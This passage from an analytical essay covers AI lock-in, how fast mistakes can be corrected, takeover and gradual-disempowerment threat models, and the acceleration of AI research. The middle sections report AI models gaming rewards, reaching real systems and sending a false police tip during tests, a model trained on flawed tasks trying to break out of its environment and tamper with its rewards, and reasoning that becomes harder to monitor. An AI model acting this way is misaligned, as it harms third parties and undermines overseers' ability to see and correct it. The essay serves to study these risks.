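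None of these proposals specifies who decides when the reflection ends. Norman thinks this might take a kind of institution that nobody knows how to build. Requiring 90% agreement would let slightly more than a tenth of the population block every proposal indefinitely, while a simple majority rule would let 51% commit everyone else forever. Option value suggests a stopping rule. If the risk is one in six per century, another century of thought is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing correctly by more than a fifth, for example from 50% to over 60%. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and people who expect to gain from an early decision will probably estimate it differently from everyone else.

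Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, describes an alternative from Owen Cotton-Barratt called "ongoing reflection", in which people think carefully before every major step and never issue a final verdict. Some steps could still be irreversible, and people would need to recognise those before taking them.

### Markets and elections instead

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government already let people find good futures without anyone describing them first. Marx correctly saw forces that pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but wrongly predicted a crisis, partly because he didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond. Goldstein and Salib suspect that people who worry about the far future are repeating his mistake.

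They find the long reflection hard to reconcile with a free economy. At 3% growth a year, output would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, so a reflection that long would either require blocking growth or end in a world very unlike the one it began in. If open debate in a growing economy already counts as reflection, humanity has been doing it for centuries, and it isn't clear what a long reflection would add.

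Their objection to viatopia concerns its threshold of 50% of the maximum value. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching viatopia. The example counts against maximising only the chance of reaching the threshold, which MacAskill's definition doesn't require. But it does raise the question of what the threshold adds to the ordinary advice to choose the option with the highest expected value.

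Simon, the commenter on MacAskill's essay, had also suggested markets as the best path to viatopia, and said that without market failures they would maximise social welfare. Ord pointed out that economists have proved only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true of a world where billions of people stay poor. Markets could reach the best outcome if wealth were first transferred in the right way, but then the transfer may be the main reason for that outcome. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, and Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy to provide it. They also acknowledge that "welfare" in these theorems means satisfying the preferences people show by what they buy. A digital mind that somebody else owns buys nothing, so its interests could fail to count in the market at all.

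Arel wants something new because AI might speed up the worst parts of the present system, such as apps that people find hard to put down, along with the best. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though, since Goldstein and Salib allow that their liberalism may be one version of viatopia and expect it to need new constitutional rules.

### A rule against permanent rules

One of those rules would deal with AI voters, who could outnumber everyone else and hold whatever opinions their makers chose. If every AI had a vote, elections would go to whoever could buy the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib consider capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast they reproduce, and think many such rules would have to be protected from change by ordinary majorities. But if AIs turn out to have interests that matter as much as ours, a permanent cap would be unjust.

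MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox": people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Even a ban on permanent rules would have to be permanent, or a majority could repeal it and entrench its own favourite law.

One response to the prospect of lock-in is to accept it and lock in whatever does the least harm. In a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says that if some values will be locked in anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory ones.

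The other response is Norman's constitutional compromise, a ban that is hard but not impossible to repeal. Suppose a society votes on the ban every 20 years, and opponents have a 10% chance of winning each vote. If they need only one win to end the ban, it will last 200 years on average. If they need two wins in a row, it will last about 2,200 years, and if they need three, about 22,000. Under the three-win rule, the ban would on average outlast the period of reflection MacAskill once pictured, yet a society that kept wanting to end it for 40 years could still do so.

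These figures assume that winning one vote doesn't help anyone win the next. A faction that won the first might spend the following 20 years taking over schools and broadcasters. If each victory raised its chance in the next vote to 90%, a ban that ended only after three defeats in a row would last only about 290 years. So delays and repeated votes protect openness only if something also stops the winners from entrenching themselves between votes.

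The same hurdles would also make mistakes hard to correct. If they protected the cap on AI votes, and everyone came to see the cap as unjust the day after a vote, AIs would still wait 60 years for an equal say. A constitution could instead make it easy to widen people's options and hard to narrow them, but it isn't always obvious which of these a change would do. Lifting the cap would give more minds a say, but if the new voters soon outnumbered everyone else, nobody could restore the cap without their consent.

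## Can mistakes be corrected along the way?

A cap on AI votes that takes 60 years to lift may be a serious injustice, but people can still lift it. If people could reverse every mistake of the transition, even slowly, the early path would matter much less, because a society that started badly could recover. Anyone who thinks the transition determines the outcome has to believe that some mistakes become permanent before people can correct them.

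This is a question of timing. Somebody has to notice the mistake, enough people have to agree on a remedy, and then they have to carry it out. They succeed if

*time to notice + time to agree + time to repair < time until the error entrenches itself*

with the clock starting on the day of the mistake. An error has entrenched itself once people no longer have a realistic chance of undoing it.

### The ozone layer

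Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went on sale around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which had ended almost all legal production of CFCs by 2010.

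Noticing took 44 years, agreeing took 13 and repairing took 23, for a total of 80 years. (If noticing ended only with the report of the hole, it took 55 years and agreeing took two, but the total is the same.) For the other side of the inequality, a NASA-led team published a simulation in 2009 of a world that never regulated CFCs. By 2065, 135 years after the first sale, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The real correction came 55 years before that date. Even then the damage wouldn't have been strictly permanent, because CFCs slowly break down once people stop releasing them.

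Much of this margin was luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have developed bromine compounds instead, and that bromine is about a hundred times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. He thought the ozone hole would then have covered the whole world, all year round, by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the chemistry. That would have been 40 to 50 years after the first sale, but the correction took 80 years, so scientists and governments could have been just as diligent and still have failed.

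People can also miss a problem when they already have the evidence. A NASA satellite had recorded the low ozone over Antarctica too, but its software flagged readings that low as probable errors.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI has built a doctrine on keeping the left side of the inequality short. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 for about nine months, for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company calls that caution disproportionate and traces it to a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Millions of users find faults that a laboratory would miss, and governments can start arguing about rules while the stakes are still low. (OpenAI also makes money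 from releasing models, so safety isn't its only reason to like this doctrine.)

Some evidence suggests that developers learn from one model to the next. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system they tested was still vulnerable.

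In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the right side of the inequality is also long. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, however fast the models improve.

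How much time people have to correct a mistake depends heavily on how fast it spreads. Suppose they notice a harmful practice when 1% of firms have adopted it, and can no longer reverse it once half have. Adoption doubles between five and six times in that interval. If each doubling takes ten years, they have about 56 years to agree and repair the damage, but if it takes six months, they have less than three years.

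Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, which they think would create single points of failure. They doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever be trusted with important decisions, because a company would first require it to prove reliable in less important ones. Most of its failures would therefore come early and do little harm.

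### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that developers can learn a great deal from weak systems. But they argue that somebody will eventually build the first AI that could take over if it tried, and that the methods for making AI safe have to work on that system the first time, because if they fail, nobody will be around to try again. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach to fix if something goes wrong in flight.

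They doubt that lessons carry over mainly because the situation changes along with the system. A bank can watch a cashier handle a till for years and still not know what that person would do with the keys to the vault and no chance of getting caught. Similarly, a weak AI may behave well because that is its best option. Developers also train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they can't look up what a system wants.

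A small improvement in ability is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if it gives the AI an option that no earlier system had. Supporters of iteration can reply that if progress is smooth, the first system able to take over will be almost identical to the one before it, but that similarity doesn't rule out a new option.

The argument rests on three premises:

- some AI system will be the first with a real chance of taking over,
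- the behaviour of weaker systems is poor evidence of what that system will do, and
- after a takeover, nobody could correct the mistake.

Hardly anyone disputes that a takeover would be hard to correct. OpenAI's doctrine depends on weaker systems being useful evidence about stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute that a single system would have a real chance of taking over, arguing that people decide how much power to give it and that many other safeguards limit what it can do.

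The disagreement can be put in numbers. Suppose the first system able to take over would have ten serious flaws if its developers had learned nothing from earlier models. Each flaw has some chance of showing up in a weaker system, where the developers fix it, and each one they miss has some chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If the flaws are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is:

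| Chance that a weaker system reveals a flaw | Every missed flaw is fatal | 1 in 10 is fatal | 1 in 100 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky and Soares would put humanity near the top left of the table. OpenAI hopes to move us down by releasing models and studying them, while Narayanan and Kapoor hope to move us to the right by making society more resilient. Either move would help a lot, and someone who expects both can be quite relaxed.

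But the flaws may not be independent. If a system behaves well only because it is weak, every test of weaker systems could miss the same flaw, and passing a hundred tests would be little more evidence of safety than passing one. This is why a long record of good behaviour does little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Gradual loss of control

Slow change could also lead humanity to lose control permanently, although both sides of this argument tend to treat it as safer than fast change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in capability or any AI planning a takeover.

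Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make what people want. In the US, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight will lose to firms that don't. Employers and students will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which will make people less competitive before the automation happens. Wages will shrink as a share of income, and human wishes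 will have less and less influence on what the economy produces.

In the milder version of this outcome, people stay rich through shares or government payments but lose their influence. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, pass on and respond to ideas, an ideology could thrive while destroying its human followers. Societies took decades to learn about spam and addictive social media, and AI could produce new hazards faster than people learn to resist them.

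Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character has done little harm, but it has spread, partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

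States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why they educate them and give them rights. Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes need their citizens less, so they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. If AI generates most of the tax revenue and runs the police, a government will have little reason to listen to its citizens and little to fear from their protests. Elections might continue, but the politicians who win them would depend on AI to draft new laws and even to interpret existing ones.

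Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on each of these systems to keep the others in check can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. That replaces the lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that make money from automation can also spend some of it lobbying for more automation.

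*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this account into a flowchart and concludes that much of the risk management would have to come late in the process, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Both measures are sensible, but the second could make citizens more dependent on the state.

A process like this could take fifty years and still fail the test. People are slow to notice the problem because the usual indicators look good. Output grows and crime may fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People are also slow to agree on a response because every firm and government gains something by delegating a bit more. Repair gets harder with time because people would use votes, strikes and boycotts to carry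 it out, and they are losing these tools.

The ozone problem was easier in this respect. CFCs damaged the atmosphere, but they didn't make governments less able to sign a treaty. Suppose a repair would take five years if people started today, and they must finish it within 40 years. If the repair always takes five years, they can wait until year 35. If the repair time doubles with every five years they wait, they have to start by about year 12, when there may be little sign of trouble.

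Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. That could reveal the loss sooner. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects that nobody in these gradual scenarios organises to stop the loss, even though people have repeatedly fought technologies that threatened them. In England, textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were.

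Resistance could even start before the danger arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superintelligence makes people act strongly enough to redirect AI development. Their actions would then make the predicted outcome less likely.

The European Union has long regulated markets and protected workers, China's government controls companies tightly, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Because of these differences, Jedlička expects several paths rather than the "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If one country kept people in charge of its economy, others could compare themselves with it and notice what they had lost. They might also notice that country falling behind, which is one of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues expect to make governments give in.

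All this is good reason to doubt that people would stay passive for decades, but it is weaker evidence that they would succeed. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some harms, like those of fossil fuels, become visible only once they are deeply entrenched. The many past cases of societies correcting themselves are also a biased sample, because the societies that failed to do so did not survive to be counted.

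Striking screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts and couldn't yet get good ones elsewhere. A strike would achieve much less if nobody needed the strikers' work. So resistance can help people notice a mistake and agree on a correction sooner, but it has to happen while those resisting still have something to withhold.

### How long AI companies took to notice

In 2026, AI companies provided some evidence that they can sometimes find and repair their own mistakes very quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, researchers saw that a model in training had started to game its rewards, partly by adding excessive caveats to score well on a measure of honesty. They went back to a version from three days earlier, before the model had learned the habit, and changed the training tasks.

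Outside training, mistakes took much longer to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

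Another incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but missed the transcripts that contained this one. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

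A disclosure by OpenAI about its own models, not an internal alarm, prompted Anthropic's July search. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, so for months each organisation may have assumed that the other had closed it.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its tests, although it had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

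Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers the false tip and other, less serious cases. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

### What they changed

Once people knew about a problem, they usually acted within days or weeks. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added monitors that can stop a model in real time. It also asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default and to check before each test that they were offline. The UK institute stopped enabling internet access by default. After the October cases, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

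The company had already made a larger repair in April. It was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them, so it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. But people had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as NASA's software had done with the ozone readings. Anthropic also admitted that its security work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. When it published that admission on 31 August, nobody at the company had found the false tip from July.

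To test whether these repairs were worth the effort, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks of the kind it had been trying to remove. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own rewards. Publicly available models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. This counts in favour of iteration, because the researchers found one cause of dangerous behaviour and studied it in a model that could do no real damage. Anthropic doesn't think flawed tasks were the only cause.

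The incidents fit the iterative picture fairly well. They did little lasting harm, and developers changed their practices each time. Nearly all the delay came from noticing the errors, so extra effort on detection would probably help most. But in every case the people making the repair still had control of the model, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose that control. A delay of seven months is tolerable only if the error takes longer than that to become entrenched.

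The incidents also show a gap in the argument from slow adoption, because several happened while developers or their partners were testing models before release. Hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganise around AI, but that does not slow down a model inside a laboratory.

### Oversight is getting harder

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four already known. No human team could have read that much, so the time it takes to notice a mistake increasingly depends on how well one AI can monitor another.

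Monitors usually check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how this kind of oversight could weaken. By December the institute had tested new models itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

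In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found that models with stronger basic training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. Neither ability perfectly measures how easy a model is to monitor, but together the findings suggest that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring models as they improve.

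Developers can also cause this problem by accident. In the spring, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Such a mistake is especially serious because it makes later mistakes harder to notice.

These findings are consistent with the 40-fold improvement in safeguards, which concerned people trying to misuse a model. A company can get better at stopping users from doing harm while getting worse at seeing what its own models are doing. If monitoring keeps weakening, the slowest part of correction in 2026 will become even slower, just as developers give AI systems longer tasks and more freedom to act.

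## How much must be decided in haste, and how much can wait?

AI monitors may help people notice mistakes sooner, but governments will probably still agree on remedies only as fast as meetings and elections allow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if technology speeds up but government decision-making doesn't.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which everything people invented, discovered and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real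 negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the United States would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

When events speed up, people have less time to decide, because human thought doesn't speed up with them, and neither do many official timetables. In 2020 the US drug regulator met to consider emergency approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the problem as if people had slowed down instead, imagining a century with all the same inventions in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

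The ozone layer shows how much the speed of government agreement could matter. If the science, the industry and the damage had all moved ten times faster, but governments had still taken 13 years to agree, the whole correction would have taken almost 20 years, including 4.4 years to notice the problem and 2.3 to repair it. Two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone after 13.5 years. To finish before then, governments would have had to agree in less than seven years, about half the time they took.

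### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if how people handle it significantly changes the expected value of the future. They set the threshold for a significant change at 0.1% of the gap in value between two extremes. In one, humanity dies out at once and without pain. In the other, people always act morally and cooperate to bring about the best outcome they can. Expected value here is based on the probabilities an ideal observer would assign when the challenge arises.

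This is broader than the usual idea of an existential risk, which Ord defines as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. If rebels could overthrow a global dictatorship but almost certainly won't, humanity keeps its potential, but the future loses most of its expected value. Smaller losses can also count. The paper gives the example of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources.

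That example is closer to the threshold than it looks. MacAskill's estimates elsewhere imply that today's world can expect about 8% of the best feasible value. Losing a hundredth of that would mean losing 0.08% of the best feasible value, which is slightly below the threshold unless the regime used its share to do harm. More developments meet the threshold for anyone who expects humanity to use its resources well.

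### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with those who would leave everything except alignment to superintelligence. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who screens compounds by hand today will mainly help patients who fall ill before the AI arrives. But people can leave a problem to superintelligence only if it is still open when the help comes. The paper therefore looks for challenges that arise too early, and for opportunities to act that disappear too early:

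| Challenge | Arises before superintelligence can help | An opportunity to act closes early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | |
| Highly destructive weapons | Yes | |
| AI's effects on public reasoning | Yes | |
| Concentration of power | Yes | Yes |
| Competition that rewards recklessness | | Yes |
| Technologies that make values permanent | | Yes |
| Treatment of digital minds | | Yes |
| Ownership of space | | Yes |
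| Nanotechnology; technology for reshaping people's preferences | Probably not | Mostly not |

(The full list of grand challenges also includes sharing abundance and "unknown unknowns", since hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen most of the next century's problems.)

The weapons include engineered pathogens and insect-sized drones. One drone for every person alive would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build them in secret. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may also arrive before AI that people trust to identify them. Someone might also seize power with AI of only moderate ability, and they would then control superintelligence once it was developed.

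Opportunities close early for several reasons. Governments are now setting rules and norms for autonomous weapons, and these precedents could affect how large a drone army countries feel free to build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. Those leaders will also rely heavily on what they already know, because they may have no time to learn the background once the explosion starts.

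The remaining reason is that people will lose their "veil of ignorance". This is Rawls's term for a situation in which people don't know what position they will occupy, and so have a reason to choose fair rules. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

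This opportunity would shrink gradually. Suppose each country values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. Two evenly matched rivals would each value half of everything at 0.71 and a coin flip for all of it at 0.5, so both would agree to split it. If one country's chance of winning rose above 71%, it would refuse an even split. At 90% it would still accept a deal that gave the other country at most 19%, and at 99% the limit would be 2%. Any of these deals would work only if the winner kept its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible.

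Early work can also affect how soon governments get AI advice and how candid it is. When the paper came out in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. A government that fixes this beforehand might get superintelligent advice a few months sooner, which could make a huge difference at that point. Developers can also decide in advance whether an AI adviser will flatter a president or challenge them.

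MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly consider the harm of acting too late. Acting early can also do harm, because a rule people write before they understand a problem may last as long as a good one.

### Dividing up space

Who should own other star systems looks like an ideal question to leave until later. Superintelligence will probably exist before anyone can send probes to settle them, and nobody today knows how to divide billions of galaxies fairly.

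But countries may set precedents much sooner. The last significant international agreement on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, mainly because senior international civil servants had told them so. These agreements would deal with more immediate matters, such as asteroid mining, but if they let whoever arrived first keep what they found, people might later apply the same rule to the stars.

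Resources in our solar system could also decide who has power on Earth. Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still benefits from that land. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A country or company that captured even a little of the rest could dominate everyone else without attacking anybody. It would also have less reason to share once it was ahead, so here too an agreement to share is more likely behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows who will lead.

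It is sensible to leave the question of who gets which stars until later, but this works only if people agree soon that nobody may start taking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international rule against sending missions beyond the Solar System without broad approval. The rule could be temporary, or similar rules could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The delay would matter very little, since reaching most of the accessible galaxies would take up to 30 billion years. A clear rule would also give other countries grounds to stop anyone who broke it while they still could.

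The rule would fail if one country became too strong for the others to stop before it launched anything. The rule would also need a carefully chosen end date. A temporary ban reduces the risk that a badly written rule lasts for 60 years, but if the ban expired during an intelligence explosion, countries would have to renegotiate it at a very bad time.

### Why research might speed up tenfold

The number of human researchers in the world grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in 2025 AI companies could run about 25 times as many copies of a model of given ability as the year before. Each copy needed about a tenth as much computing power, and the companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power in total. This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the research. Once AI does as much as people do, total research effort will grow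 at something like AI's rate.

Progress won't grow as fast as effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and make the easy discoveries first. The paper represents both problems with a standard economic model:

*growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4*

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. For technology to start advancing ten times as fast, effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to sustain that pace as ideas become harder to find. After ten years, effort must be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620, times its starting level. In the paper's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year for a decade, which multiplies it by about ten million.

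Research also takes laboratories, machines and experiments that can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000 times, which still leaves a wide margin. They add that AI could reuse old data, design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers.

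But the margin depends on the model. In a variant that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Phil Trammell, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do, because the remaining experiments have to happen one after another. Ten million times as much effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They accept that their case is no longer clear in this variant. So the main uncertainty may be how much of research consists of waiting for earlier experiments to finish, rather than how quickly AI improves.

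### How fast AI research was moving in 2026

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it already had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day its human researchers worked. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

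In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

If the odds of success keep growing as quickly as they did between March and October, agents will complete about 92% of these tasks by March 2028. A project that strings ten of them together would then succeed without help about four times in ten, compared with once in 2,400 now. (This assumes that agents never go back and repair an earlier mistake, so it is probably too harsh on them.)

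The work left to people also limits how much automation speeds up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, projects would take half as long. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power may be another.

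For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

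METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Still, a doubling at one AI company is far short of a tenfold acceleration of technology in general.

Mathematics has already changed faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected progress to speed up first in subjects that depend mainly on reasoning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to hundreds of important AI results, including a Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will follow because AI companies care mostly about whether a method works, not why. He expects superintelligence by 2030. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment, while a proof only needs to be checked.

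### The slower forecasts

Most forecasters expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey the institute ran in April and May. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance of its happening by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

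OpenAI could meet its goal and these medians could still be right, because AI might automate AI research decades before it can outperform top professionals in every occupation. But in an intelligence explosion, the second milestone would soon follow the first, so a median of 2050 suggests that many forecasters doubt an intelligence explosion will happen soon.

The survey also predates most of the evidence from OpenAI and METR, and one of its shorter-term forecasts soon looked cautious. The experts' median forecast was that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a preview model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every forecaster it follows who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas only one of them had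 done so in 2025. When forecasts swing this much from year to year, none of them should carry too much weight.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, the acceleration begins with AI research, and they allow that technology in general might take a few more years to speed up. A government that waited for productivity figures to confirm an intelligence explosion might therefore start preparing after the time for the most urgent decisions had passed.

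MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on an earlier signal, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Even that point could be hard to recognise. OpenAI's 46% is close to half, but it covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

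The evidence makes a much faster decade plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. That is enough to justify cheap preparations, such as training officials to use AI, as well as agreements that take effect only if the acceleration comes.

### Promises to pause

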